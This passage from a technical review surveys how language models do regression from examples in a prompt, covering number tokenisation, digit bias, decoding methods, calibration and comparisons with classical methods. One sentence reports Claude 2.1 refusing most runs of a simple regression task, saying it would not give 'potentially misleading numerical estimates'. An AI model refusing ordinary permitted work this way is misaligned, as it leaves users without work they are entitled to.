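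*OmniPred* (2024) provides some direct evidence on regression. It trained a language model specifically to predict numbers, and compared writing the target's digits one by one with merging them into one of about 18,000 tokens. When the model learned from a single task, the error on records from machine-learning experiments was 0.21 with separate digits and 0.73 with merged ones. With training data from many tasks, it was 0.15 either way. This fits the results on addition and suggests that enough training removes the disadvantage of merging digits. The effect may be small for general-purpose language models, which have far more training text and need only about a thousand tokens for their groups of three digits.

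### Comparing models that split numbers differently

If the way a model splits numbers changes what it has to learn, a comparison between two models is partly a comparison between their tokenisers. Baeumel and colleagues checked how often researchers account for this in 120 papers on mathematical or numerical reasoning from four major language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Only 11 papers mentioned how the tested models split numbers. Another 83, or 69%, compared models with different schemes without mentioning the difference. Of the rest, 20 tested only one kind of model and 6 used models whose tokenisers Baeumel and colleagues could not determine.

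*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Claude was strong at comparing decimals, Gemini at counting digits and GPT at comparing whole numbers, and linked these differences to the models' tokenisers. But the models also differ in size, training data and much else, so it is hard to isolate the tokeniser's effect.

Requeima and colleagues found that a wider range of targets raises regression error in models that write numbers one digit at a time. GPT-4o writes a three-digit number as one token, so the result may not hold for it.

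### A preference for small digits

Numbers in ordinary text begin with small digits more often than with large ones. Benford's law gives the probability that a number starts with the digit d as log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which is about 30% for 1 and less than 5% for 9. In *Benford's Curse*, Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) counted digits in Olmo-Mix-1124, a 22.4-terabyte open collection of training text, and found a very similar pattern.

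To see whether models pick up this preference, Shao and colleagues built seven sets of over a thousand problems each. The sets covered addition and subtraction, multiplication, division, evaluating a formula, finding roots, solving equations and continuing a sequence. They chose the problems so that every digit from 0 to 9 was equally common in the correct answers, then tested six open models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral.

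All six models wrote small digits too often. In Mistral-7B's output, the digit 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits instead of 10%. The preference was stronger in mistakes, where the first wrong digit roughly followed Benford's law. This suggests that the models default to common digits when their predictions are uncertain.

Shao and colleagues traced the preference to certain neurons in the later layers and switched off the 0.01% that most favoured the digit 1. In the four models they altered, 1 became less common on every task. When Mistral-7B calculated roots, for example, the digit's share fell from 21.6% to 10.7%. Accuracy changed by only −1.4 to +1.3 percentage points. So these neurons influence which digit a model writes, but the preference explains only a small part of the models' errors.

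In regression, a preference for small leading digits could make predictions too low when the true values start with 8 or 9. None of the seven tasks tests this, because each question has an exact answer that the model can calculate or infer from a rule. The closest evidence comes from *Can LLMs predict the convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent?* (2024), in which Zekri, Benechehab and Redko asked language models to predict the next value in a series of numbers. In their first experiments with three-digit tokens, the models almost always gave numbers above 10 a probability near zero. They attributed this to the rarity of larger numbers in training text, and switched to Llama 2, which splits numbers into single digits.

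That finding can't hold for regression in general, since GPT-4o-mini, which uses three-digit tokens, gave usable estimates of house prices in the study by Geerts and colleagues. Zekri and colleagues also report no error figures for the models they rejected. The preference for small digits is well documented in arithmetic and related tasks, but there is no good evidence yet that it distorts regression. A simple, direct test would be to multiply all the flat prices by three, so that 305 becomes 915. Predictions that were consistently too low only after this change would be evidence of the bias.

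The preference might help when a prompt has few examples. Many real quantities, such as incomes and populations, roughly follow Benford's law, so small leading digits are a reasonable first guess. The preference is a problem only if it persists when the examples suggest a larger digit.

### Giving tokens a numeric value

In *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*, Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu (2026) try to give the model each number's size directly by placing an extra token before the number. A small network calculates this token's vector from the number's value, whereas an ordinary token always has the same vector. The price 305 would still appear as "3", "0" and "5", preceded by a vector that represents 305 as a whole. When the model writes a number, the value isn't known yet, so the model uses its own internal estimate.

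They trained networks with GPT-2's design from scratch on about 22 million number problems and tested two versions of the small network that calculates the vector. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers.

| Task | Standard model | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 68.7 | 72.0 | 72.4 |
| Addition | 66.0 | 68.2 | 68.2 |
| Multiplication | 24.5 | 34.0 | 36.7 |
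| Division with a fraction as the answer | 46.4 | 63.5 | 64.6 |
| Remainder after division | 7.6 | 5.9 | 5.1 |

The gains are largest for multiplication and division, small for addition and absent for remainders. The method doubles the computation needed for training. Dutulescu and colleagues did not test the method on regression or add the extra token to a language model already trained on ordinary text.

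Other methods replace the digits altogether and represent each number with one token. Kreitner and colleagues compare three of them:

- xVal multiplies a single learned vector by the number's value. This gives the model a direct measure of size, but all values have to fit between −5 and 5, which limits the range and precision.
- FoNE describes a number by its position on a set of waves of different lengths. This makes addition easy but multiplication hard.
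- BitTokens, their own method, uses the binary format in which computers store decimal numbers. With it, even small models learned to do basic arithmetic almost perfectly.

Regression may benefit less than these results suggest. Kreitner and colleagues score answers by the share of 15 digits that are correct before the first mistake. Leading models that answered without extended reasoning scored below 60% on multiplication and division. But a score of 20% means that the first three digits are right, and few regression problems allow more precise predictions than that. The accuracy of a price estimate of 305 for a flat depends much more on how informative the examples are than on whether the model can calculate a fourth digit.

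## Getting a number and its uncertainty out of the model

For each token in its reply, a language model computes a probability for every token it could produce. The simplest way to get a prediction is to have a program take the most probable token at each step, which is called greedy decoding, and convert the resulting text into a number. Vacareanu and colleagues did this by setting the temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is, to 0. At a temperature of 1, the program draws each token with the probability the model gave it, and lower temperatures favour the most probable tokens more strongly. Other methods use the probabilities themselves, or many randomly sampled replies, to get a better estimate and a measure of its uncertainty.

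### Finding the number in the reply

A program can read a reply of "305" directly, but it needs a fixed rule to find the prediction in a longer reply, and every simple rule fails on some of these. Taking the first number works for "305, because larger flats cost more" but returns 70 from "For a flat of 70 m², I estimate 305". Taking the last number works for both but returns 10 from "305, give or take 10". *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) took the last number when scoring replies during further training of a model. A reply without any number scored −11, just below the worst possible score for a numeric answer, −10.

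Vacareanu and colleagues received some empty replies and some refusals. In their main experiments, with 100 runs per dataset, the worst case was 11 unusable replies, from Mistral Medium. Claude 3 Opus gave at most two and GPT-4 none. The older Claude 2.1 failed in 71% of runs on a linear dataset with one feature, usually because it declined to give "potentially misleading numerical estimates without proper context". The five recent models that Ma and colleagues tested almost never failed in this way.

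A researcher can skip an unusable reply, replace it with a default value such as 0, or keep sampling until a number appears. A default of 0 would miss the price of the new flat by 305, so a few failures could dominate the average error. Skipping could make the average error too low, because the skipped cases may be the hard ones.

An error figure can be misleading if the share of failed replies isn't reported with it. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models for 400 population statistics, such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes, without giving any examples. With 2,000 tokens for reasoning, DeepSeek-Reasoner often ran out before it wrote an answer, and 88.8% of its replies were unusable. The median error of the rest was only 5.9%. With 16,000 tokens it answered every question, and the median error rose to 24.2%.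 Hobor and colleagues explain that the questions it answered with 2,000 tokens tended to be easier.

### Why greedy decoding can miss the most probable value

Suppose the target is the number of weeks a flat takes to sell, and the model's probabilities are 0.4 for 9, 0.3 for 10 and 0.3 for 11. The most probable value is 9. If the model writes one digit at a time, its first token is "9" with probability 0.4 or "1" with probability 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. Greedy decoding picks "1", so the answer must be 10 or 11. If each number had its own token, greedy decoding would pick 9.

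But 9 is the best answer only if an answer must be exactly right to count. The table shows how each answer would do on average if the model's probabilities were correct.

| Answer | Chance of an exact hit | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (most probable value) | 40% | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| 9.9 (mean) | 0% | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 10 (median) | 30% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 11 | 30% | 1.10 | 1.90 |

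The mean has the lowest squared error and the median the lowest absolute error. This holds for any set of probabilities. Write Y for the unknown target, m for its mean and a for the answer. Since Y − a = (Y − m) + (m − a), squaring both sides and averaging over Y gives

average of (Y − a)² = average of (Y − m)² + (m − a)²

The cross term, 2(m − a)(Y − m), disappears because Y − m averages to zero. The first term on the right is the variance, which doesn't depend on the answer a. The second term is zero only if a = m, so the mean is the best answer. In the example, the variance is 0.69, and answering 10 instead of 9.9 adds 0.1² = 0.01.

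The median minimizes the expected absolute error. Raising the answer by a small amount reduces the error by that amount if the target lies above the answer, and increases it by the same amount otherwise. Raising the answer therefore lowers the expected error as long as more than half of the probability lies above it. The probability above 9 is 0.6, so moving from 9 to 10 lowers the expected error by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The probability above 10 is only 0.3, so moving from 10 to 11 raises the expected error by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

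### Regression-aware inference

*Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* (Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method in which the user chooses which error to minimize, samples several replies at random, and takes their mean for squared error or their median for absolute error. In one example, a model predicts how many stars a customer gave a keyboard "suitable for fast typers". It gives a probability of 0.3 to one star, 0.3 to three and 0.4 to five. The most probable rating is five, but the median is three, which is never more than two stars off.

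They tested the method on Google's PaLM-2 models with 16 samples per question, giving more weight to answers with higher probability. In rating the similarity of two sentences from 0 to 5, the mean lowered the root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared error) compared with greedy decoding, from 1.078 to 1.028 for the smallest model and from 0.628 to 0.610 for the largest. In predicting star ratings, the median lowered the MAE from 0.495 to 0.474 for the smallest model and from 0.294 to 0.291 for the largest.

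These gains of 1% to 5% tended to shrink as the models grew. Lukasik and colleagues note that larger models sometimes concentrate their probability on fewer answers, which leaves less difference between the mean, the median and the greedy answer. The method also needs 16 replies instead of one. If the possible targets lie in a narrow range, a program can instead get the model's probability for each candidate, such as 0, 0.5, 1 and so on up to 5. On the similarity task, scoring candidates this way had a slightly higher error than sampling at all three sizes of FLAN-T5, another family of models.

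Su and Lease (2026), in *RELISH*, point out that the mean still comes from the probabilities of numbers written as text, so quirks of the tokeniser can affect it. Their method avoids this with a trained output layer.

In-context regression seems at first to offer much stronger evidence for combining samples. In the comparison with Llama-2-7B described earlier, Requeima and colleagues took the median of many samples and had about a quarter of the error of Vacareanu and colleagues' single guess, but they had also sorted the examples. All the trials used one function, a rising line with waves:

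y = x + 10 sin(5πx/100) + 10 cos(6πx/100), with x between 0 and 100

Other results suggest that the sorting mattered more than the median. On a similar wavy line, sorting alone cut Mixtral's error by about 60%. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs without Autoregression* (Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) tests the median more cleanly, also with Llama-2-7B. When the model predicted the next value of a series, taking the median of 100 samples instead of the greedy answer lowered the mean squared error by 17%, which is a drop of about 9% in root mean squared error. The tasks and models differ, so these results can't show exactly how much of the gap comes from each change, but it would be a mistake to credit most of it to the median.

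### From token probabilities to a density

The spread of randomly sampled replies also indicates how uncertain a prediction is. Requeima and colleagues drew 50 replies for each new row, discarded any that weren't numbers, and used the middle 95% of the rest as an interval. Sampling is slow, and the ends of the interval are rough because only about one of the 50 replies lies beyond each end.

Their second method calculates the probability of a given number directly from the token probabilities. Suppose all prices in the prompt have one decimal place and the model writes one digit at a time. For a price of 304.5, the calculation might look like this.

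| Text so far | Next token | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 3 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 30 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 304 | . | 1.0 |
| 304. | 5 | 0.1 |
| 304.5 | end of number | 1.0 |

The product is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 1.0 × 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.02. The text "304.5" stands for every price from 304.5 up to 304.6, a bin of width 0.1. Dividing the probability by the width gives a density of 0.02 / 0.1 = 0.2 per thousand euros. With n decimal places, the width is 10⁻ⁿ.

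Dividing each bin's probability by its width makes results with different rounding comparable. A second decimal place would create ten times as many bins, each with about a tenth of the probability and a tenth of the width, so the density would stay about the same.

The last row of the table prevents mistaking the probability of a number's first digits for the probability of the number itself. Suppose the probability of "1" is 0.5 and the probability of "2" after it is 0.4. Their product, 0.2, is the probability that the number begins with "12", which includes 120 and 1,250 as well as 12. Requeima and colleagues therefore put an end token, such as a line break, after every value in the prompt and include its probability in the product. If a line break follows "12" with probability 0.7, the probability of 12 is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, and the other 0.06 belongs to longer numbers.

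The result for "12" may not equal the model's probability for the whole range from 12 to 13, since the model could also write 12.5. Requeima and colleagues compared their densities with histograms of 1,000 samples for three functions. The two looked similar, but this was only a visual check.

Scoring one known value this way takes a single pass through the model. For the 40 predictions in the timing test described earlier, scoring took one second and sampling took 81. Drawing the whole density curve would require scoring every possible value, so sampling remains the practical way to get an interval.

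A density also lets us score a prediction's uncertainty along with its accuracy. The usual score is the negative logarithm of the density at the true value, and lower is better. If the flat sold for 304.5, the score would be −ln(0.2), or about 1.6. If the density at that price were 0.02, the score would be 3.9. A method scores badly if its distribution is narrow and far from the true value, or if its distribution is too wide.

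Requeima and colleagues compared Mixtral-8x7B with a Gaussian process on 12 functions of one input, with 5 to 75 examples. Mixtral had the better score on 10 functions and an equal or lower MAE on 8. Gaussian processes are a strong baseline for uncertainty, but this one made the same standard smoothness assumption for all 12 functions.

The density method can't be used with every model. *JoLT* (Shysheya, Bronskill and colleagues, 2025) extends it to tables with several targets, but limits its experiments to Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5. The experiments required models that write one digit per token and give access to token probabilities, which companies often withhold for their own models. Sampling doesn't require one-digit tokens or access to the probabilities.

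### Predicting several values together

Some questions involve more than one new row. An investor buying two flats in the same building may care about their total price. If both prices depend on how popular the street is, they will tend to be high together or low together.

Requeima and colleagues describe two ways to predict values jointly. The independent form gives each new row its own prompt and multiplies the probabilities:

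p(A, B) = p(A) × p(B)

The chained form, mentioned earlier, adds the answer for A to the prompt before predicting B:

p(A, B) = p(A) × p(B given A)

Suppose flats A and B are each equally likely to cost 300 or 320. In the independent form, the probability that both cost 300 is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. In the chained form, a price of 300 for A might raise the probability of 300 for B to 0.9, so the joint probability would be 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Only the chained form can represent a link between the two prices.

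The drawback is that the result depends on which flat comes first. In probability theory, p(A) × p(B given A) equals p(B) × p(A given B), but a language model computes these four quantities from four different prompts, so the two products can differ. If flat B came first, the model might give 300 a probability of 0.6 for that flat, and then give flat A's value a probability of 0.8, which makes 0.48 instead of 0.45. The independent form avoids this because it never puts one prediction into the prompt for another.

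Requeima and colleagues measured the effect of order with Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-70B and Mixtral, using ten random orders of the new points. Every order gave the true values a higher joint probability than treating the points as independent did, and the orders differed comparatively little. So in these tests, the inconsistency between orders did less harm than ignoring the links between points. The same problem arises when a model predicts several targets for one row. Shysheya and colleagues predicted both the alcohol content and the quality rating of a wine, and the joint probability depends on which comes first.

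### Reading the prediction before the model writes it

Sampling takes a lot of computation because each sample needs several tokens, and each token needs another pass through the model. Piskorz and colleagues tested whether a single pass is enough. They trained probes on the model's internal activity, recorded before it had written any digit, to predict what its samples would look like.

Each prompt was a series of numbers separated by commas, and the task was to predict the next number. The probe took as input the 4,096 values that represent the prompt's final token in each of the last eight layers of Llama-2-7B. It worked in two parts because targets ranged from below 1 to around 10,000, and the largest would otherwise dominate training.

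1. A classifier predicts the order of magnitude, which is the power of ten just below the number. For 305 this is 2, since 10² = 100.
2. A second network predicts the number divided by that power of ten, here 3.05.

The final prediction combines the three most probable orders of magnitude, weighted by their probabilities. Piskorz and colleagues trained separate probes for the mean, the median and the greedy answer, using about 66,000 artificial series and 100 samples from the model for each.

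The classifier found the right order of magnitude more than 90% of the time. The next table gives mean squared errors for series with values between −1 and 1. The first column of errors compares the probe with the model's own answers, and the other two compare the probe and the model's answers with the true next value.

| Statistic | Probe against the model | Probe against the truth | Model against the truth |
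|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.006 | 0.0562 | 0.0555 |
| Median | 0.006 | 0.0561 | 0.0553 |
| Greedy answer | 0.015 | 0.0652 | 0.0668 |

The probes closely reproduced the model's mean and median. Using the last value of the series to predict them would have given an error of 0.087. The probes were much less accurate at predicting the true values, but only because the model was too. Both the model and the probes still had lower errors against the true values than a Gaussian process fitted to each series, which had an error of 0.0717. A user would have to average 20 to 25 samples from the model to match the accuracy of the probe for the mean.

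An error of 0.006 corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.08, so the probes recovered the first decimal place fairly well but not the later ones. This agrees with Baeumel and colleagues' finding that models with single-digit tokens hold little information about later digits before they write them. The probes may also have done part of the forecasting themselves, since the model's internal activity contains information about the series that a trained network can use even if the model would not. The greedy probe's error against the truth was slightly lower than the model's (0.0652 versus 0.0668), which fits this explanation because a perfect copy of the model would have had the same error.

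To recover the uncertainty, Piskorz and colleagues trained a second kind of probe to predict quantiles. The 90% quantile is the value that 90% of the samples fall below. For this quantile, the training penalises a guess that is too low nine times as much as one that is too high by the same amount, so the best guess leaves 10% of the samples above it. Equal penalties give the median.

On new artificial series, the probe's 90% intervals contained 90.5% to 91.3% of the model's samples, depending on the scale of the data. For real series, Piskorz and colleagues trained the probe on some series from each of 31 datasets and tested it on others from the same datasets, where its 90% intervals contained 88.5% of the samples. Coverage fell to 82.1% on datasets that were absent from its training, and to 67.7% for a probe trained only on artificial series. They suspect that the lower coverage is mainly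 due to scale, since the real values ranged from thousandths to trillions.

Such a probe requires access to the model's internal activity and many samples for training, and each model needs its own probe. A probe would save time for someone making many similar predictions with an open model, but not for someone using a chatbot to make predictions from a single table.

### Whether the uncertainty can be trusted

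The quantile probes' intervals contained the right share of the model's samples, but this does not show that the intervals are calibrated. A method is calibrated if its 90% intervals contain the true value 90% of the time. If a model always answered between 300 and 302, a perfect probe would predict that narrow range even if flats sold for anything from 250 to 350.

For recent models, most of the evidence concerns intervals that the model writes itself, such as "305, from 290 to 320". *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked eleven models for 90% intervals on 1,000 questions about quantities in the news, with answers from after the models' training. The models could first search a collection of older articles. Gemini 3.1 Pro's intervals contained the true value 79.1% of the time, compared with 76.4% for Grok 4, 75.3% for GPT-5.4 and 61.5% for DeepSeek v3.2, the lowest of the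 eleven.

Coverage also fell as the true values grew. Most models covered more than 80% of true values between 1 and 10, but most covered less than 65% of those above 100,000. The intervals were still informative, because all the models tended to give wider ones when their estimates were further off.

Hobor and colleagues found far worse calibration on their population statistics, where the models' 95% intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. More reasoning made the intervals wider but did not consistently improve their coverage. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) also reports coverage below the stated level, on questions that call for rough estimates of size.

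None of these tests gave the model rows of examples. Examples show how much the target varies between similar cases, so intervals could be more accurate in regression. Requeima and colleagues got good scores against the Gaussian process, which is some evidence for this, but they used Mixtral and measured uncertainty from samples and token probabilities instead of written intervals.

Results from those older models may not carry over to chatbots, because the training that turns a language model into an assistant can distort its probabilities. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six models before and after this training, on tasks that did not involve regression. On average, accuracy rose by 3.7%, but the gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 13.1%.

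Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, show how training can make uncertainty estimates worse in regression. They trained models to predict properties of molecules and computer programs, among other things, and used the spread of 32 sampled answers as the uncertainty. One version received a reward based on the squared error of each answer. Any spread lowers that reward, so the training pushes all the answers towards a single value. The coverage of this version's 90% intervals was off by 0.42 on average, compared with 0.15 for ordinary fine-tuning. A reward that judged the sampled answers as a group, and gave credit for useful spread, reduced the error to 0.03. All three figures were measured after a statistical correction of the spread, so the correction could not fix the intervals once the answers had become almost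 identical.

When the stated intervals vary sensibly from case to case, a correction can work well. Hobor and colleagues used conformal prediction, which adjusts intervals by checking them against known answers. They set aside 30% of their questions and divided the error on each by the width of the stated interval. They then took roughly the 95th percentile of these ratios and used it to rescale the intervals for the remaining questions. With a ratio of 1.5, a stated interval of 295 to 315 around an estimate of 305 would become 305 ± 1.5 × 20, or 275 to 335. Coverage then came close to 95% for most combinations of model and dataset.

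The same correction should work for in-context regression if the new rows resemble the ones set aside. A 95% interval requires setting aside at least 19 rows with known targets, and preferably many more. This is a serious drawback with small datasets, because each row set aside is one fewer example for the prompt.

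## Accuracy on formulas, and which known method the predictions resemble

Formulas are a good test of accuracy because the correct output is known for every input, and researchers can generate data that no model has seen. A model's errors can also suggest how it makes its predictions, since linear regression, nearest neighbours and Gaussian processes make different kinds of mistakes.

### Linear formulas

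Vacareanu and colleagues tested 12 language models from 2023 and early 2024: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Opus and Sonnet, Gemini Pro, Mistral Medium, Mixtral 8x7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 2 70B, Code Llama 70B, Yi 34B and DBRX. Each prompt held 50 examples and one new row, and they repeated each test on 100 random datasets. For the linear formulas, they drew the features from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, multiplied them by weights between 0 and 100, and added no noise.

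One of these datasets had three features, of which only one affected the target.

| Method | MAE |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.12 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.14 |
| GPT-4 | 2.26 |
| Gradient boosting | 2.58 |
| Random forest | 5.32 |

With weights in this range, always guessing the mean would miss by about 40. Linear regression doesn't reach zero error because the numbers are rounded to two decimal places. A rounded input is off by 0.0025 on average, which becomes an error of about 0.125 when multiplied by a typical weight of 50. Claude 3 Opus therefore came close to the lowest error any method could achieve.

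But this is an unusually easy problem. Without noise, the target is the useful feature times a constant, so a model only has to find the right column and divide one number by another. When Vacareanu and colleagues let Claude 3 Opus explain an answer on data with a single feature, it described dividing two of the targets by their inputs, which gave 39.77 and 39.82, and then multiplying the new input by 39.8.

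That shortcut fails when two or three features matter, and Claude 3 Opus ranked lower on those datasets. Even so, both it and GPT-4 beat gradient boosting on all six linear datasets. None of those datasets had more than three features, though, and accuracy drops much further in tables with many columns.

### Curved formulas and random networks

For curved relationships, Vacareanu and colleagues used three formulas that the statistician Jerome Friedman published in 1991 and that have since become standard tests. The second is

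y = √( x₁² + (x₂x₃ − 1/(x₂x₄))² )

Claude 3 Opus had an MAE of 6.4 on this formula, and GPT-4 had an MAE of 32.8. The targets in one of the prompts averaged 374, so Claude's typical error was about 2%. Only linear regression with polynomial features, which adds the squares and products of the features as extra columns, did better than Claude. That method suits the formula well because x₂x₃ is usually much larger than the other terms, so y is close to a simple product.

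Because Friedman's formulas may have appeared in the models' training data, Vacareanu and colleagues wrote five of their own. On the rising line with waves described earlier, eight of the ten best methods were language models, and DBRX beat every conventional method. They also generated data from two neural networks with random weights. The table gives average ranks among more than 50 methods, where 1 is best.

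| Method | Linear (6 datasets) | Friedman (3) | New formulas (5) | Random networks (2) | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 7.7 | 4.0 | 7.2 | 17.0 | 8.0 |
| GPT-4 | 12.8 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 22.5 | 13.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 27.2 | 26.0 | 22.4 | 29.0 | 25.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 31.8 | 28.7 | 32.8 | 40.5 | 32.6 |
| Linear regression | 1.2 | 16.0 | 25.8 | 10.0 | 12.8 |
| Linear regression, polynomial features | 2.5 | 3.0 | 16.0 | 8.0 | 7.5 |
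| Gradient boosting | 24.8 | 8.7 | 9.6 | 8.5 | 15.0 |
| Random forest | 31.5 | 14.3 | 17.2 | 17.0 | 22.0 |
| Nearest neighbours | 32.7 | 27.3 | 23.6 | 11.0 | 26.1 |
| Support vector machine | 44.8 | 29.7 | 32.8 | 11.0 | 34.0 |
| Always guess the mean | 48.5 | 43.0 | 34.2 | 33.5 | 41.1 |

Claude 3 Opus came second overall, but it did poorly on one of the five new formulas. Its ranks on the five had a mean of 7.2 and a standard deviation of 12.76, and the only set of ranks that fits both figures is 1, 1, 2, 2 and 30.

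The random networks were hard for every language model. Claude 3 Opus was less accurate than nearest neighbours, and Llama 2 70B did worse than always guessing the mean. This may be because the text that models learn from contains many lines, waves and products but few patterns like those a random network produces. Two datasets are too few to confirm this.

Another test replaced the numeric features with letters. Each of five letters had a hidden value, and the target was a weighted sum of these values. The language models still beat the rules that ignore the features, so they can learn from examples even when the inputs aren't written as numbers.

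Vacareanu and colleagues also tried five public datasets of real measurements. The table gives the MAE in each dataset's own unit (tens of millions for the films).

| Dataset | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gradient boosting | Random forest | Guess the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver disorders | 2.55 | 3.04 | 2.57 | 2.62 | 2.79 |
| Property prices | 5.25 | 5.08 | 4.30 | 5.72 | 11.12 |
| Diabetes | 50.3 | 54.1 | 48.0 | 41.3 | 68.0 |
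| Servo motors | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 1.43 |
| Films | 5.48 | 4.51 | 3.03 | 3.02 | 6.20 |

Gradient boosting beat Claude 3 Opus on all five datasets, and beat GPT-4 on all but the liver data, where the difference was tiny. The language models did worse on these datasets than on the formulas, even though they could have seen the datasets in training. Real data are noisy and don't follow an exact rule, so a method that is good at finding exact rules has less of an advantage.

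### Whether untuned baselines flatter the models

Vacareanu and colleagues defend the default settings of their baselines by arguing that software developers have refined them over many years. This argument is weak for some of the methods. The support vector machine, for example, did barely better on linear data than always guessing the mean. Its default settings limit how far predictions can move away from a constant, and the limit is much too tight for targets that range over a hundred or more, so beating this version of the method means very little. Rescaling the features didn't help (the average rank went from 44.8 to 45.5), as one would expect if the scale of the target is the problem.

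Tuning matters less for the other comparisons. Ordinary linear regression has no settings to tune, and it beat every language model on most of the linear datasets. For nearest neighbours, Vacareanu and colleagues tried 70 combinations of settings, varying the number of neighbours, the distance measure and whether closer neighbours count for more. Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet beat all 70 on every dataset in that comparison. Language models were the nine best methods on all but one of those datasets.

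Random forests and gradient boosting are harder to judge. Both approximate a slope by a series of steps, which is inefficient when there are only 50 examples and the true relationship is exactly linear. Better settings would reduce their error but wouldn't remove this limitation. On the three-feature dataset, GPT-4's error was only slightly lower than gradient boosting's (2.26 against 2.58), so tuning could easily have reversed that result. Tuning probably wouldn't have brought gradient boosting's error down to Claude 3 Opus's 0.14.

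### How quickly the error falls

Vacareanu and colleagues also used regret to measure how predictions improve as the number of examples grows. Regret is a method's total loss so far minus the total loss of the best fixed strategy chosen in hindsight. On data without noise, the true formula is a fixed strategy with almost no loss, so the regret is roughly the sum of the method's own errors, which they plotted.

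The shape of the curve shows how fast the errors shrink. Suppose a method's first error is 10.

| Error after t examples | Total after 100 examples | Shape of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (no improvement) | 1,000 | Straight line |
| 10/√t | 186 | Square root |
| 10/t | 52 | Logarithm |

They fitted these three shapes for each model on each of seven datasets and recorded which had the highest R². For Claude 3 Opus, the best fit was a logarithm on three datasets, a square root on three and a straight line on the first Friedman formula. For GPT-4, it was a logarithm on two, a square root on four and a straight line on the same Friedman formula. For Mistral 7B, it was a straight line on six of the seven.

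The stronger models clearly make better use of additional examples. Vacareanu and colleagues also conclude that these models approach the best possible predictions as the number of examples grows. They base this on which of three curves best fits the average of three runs, which can't establish what happens beyond the range tested.

In a separate experiment, GPT-4's predictions kept improving as the number of examples rose from 20 to 500. Across five formulas and all dataset sizes, GPT-4 beat random forests in 92% of the comparisons, gradient boosting in 51%, and linear regression with polynomial features in 40%.

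### Against a tuned Gaussian process

A Gaussian process is a stronger baseline for curves of one variable than those above. Requeima and colleagues used one in the comparison on 12 functions described earlier, where Mixtral-8x7B usually had the better uncertainty score. They tuned its noise level and length scale (the distance over which targets stay similar) by fitting them to the examples. The table gives the MAE for each function, averaged over seven different numbers of examples and three random draws.

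| Function | Gaussian process | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Straight line | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Logarithm | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Line times sine | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Beat (two interfering waves) | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| x times sine | 12.79 | 12.45 |
| Quadratic | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Sinc (a fading wave) | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Line plus cosine | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Gaussian wave | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Sine | 0.22 | 0.27 |
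| Sigmoid | 0.37 | 0.51 |

Mixtral's clearest wins include the line, the logarithm and the exponential, which all keep rising or falling. The Gaussian process did better on several of the waves. Where examples are missing, this kind of Gaussian process drifts back towards an average value, which is a poor guess for a line that keeps rising. A Gaussian process with a built-in linear trend would probably have done better on the line, the logarithm and the exponential. Using the language model didn't require choosing a trend, which is convenient, but the results don't show that it beats a Gaussian process designed for the problem.

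### Functions drawn from known Gaussian processes

Akata and colleagues instead used Gaussian processes to generate the functions. A Gaussian process has a kernel, a formula for how similar the outputs for two inputs should be, given the distance between the inputs. A researcher who knows the kernel behind the data also knows the best way to predict from the data, and can use those predictions as a standard for how well any method could do.

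They chose two very different kernels. With the variance set to 1, the similarity of two outputs at distance d is

- e^(−d/ℓ) for the Matérn ½ kernel, which produces jagged functions like a graph of share prices;
- e^(−d²/2ℓ) for the squared exponential kernel, which produces smooth curves.

A larger length scale ℓ keeps outputs similar over longer distances. Akata and colleagues used length scales of 1 and 8 and functions with one to four inputs. For each combination, they drew 200 functions and took 50 random points from each, with noise added. The model was given between 0 and 49 of these points and predicted the next one.

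The main experiments used Qwen-3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion weights, stored at reduced precision to save memory. These 2025 models are newer than those in the two studies above but well behind the leading models of late 2026.

The models' errors were generally higher than the error of a Gaussian process fitted to the same examples, and lower than the expected error of copying the target of the nearest example. As the number of examples grew, the models' errors approached that of the Gaussian process. The model with 14 billion parameters was clearly better than the one with 8 billion, but increasing the size to 32 billion brought no significant further gain.

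For functions with a short length scale, the models even beat the Gaussian process when they had only a few examples. On average, no method can predict better than a Gaussian process with exactly the right settings, but this one may have had to estimate some of its settings from too little data.

The nearest-neighbour reference may be much easier to beat than it looks. Akata and colleagues give a variance of 0.001 for the functions and the same for the noise, so a model that ignored the inputs and always answered the mean would have an error variance of 0.001 + 0.001 = 0.002. Copying a neighbour adds the neighbour's noise to the target's own, so its error variance is at least 0.002 even if the neighbour is extremely close, and up to 0.004 if it is far away.

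The paper has no guess-the-mean baseline that would rule this out. A later analysis in the paper sets the variance of the functions to 1, which would make the nearest neighbour much harder to beat.

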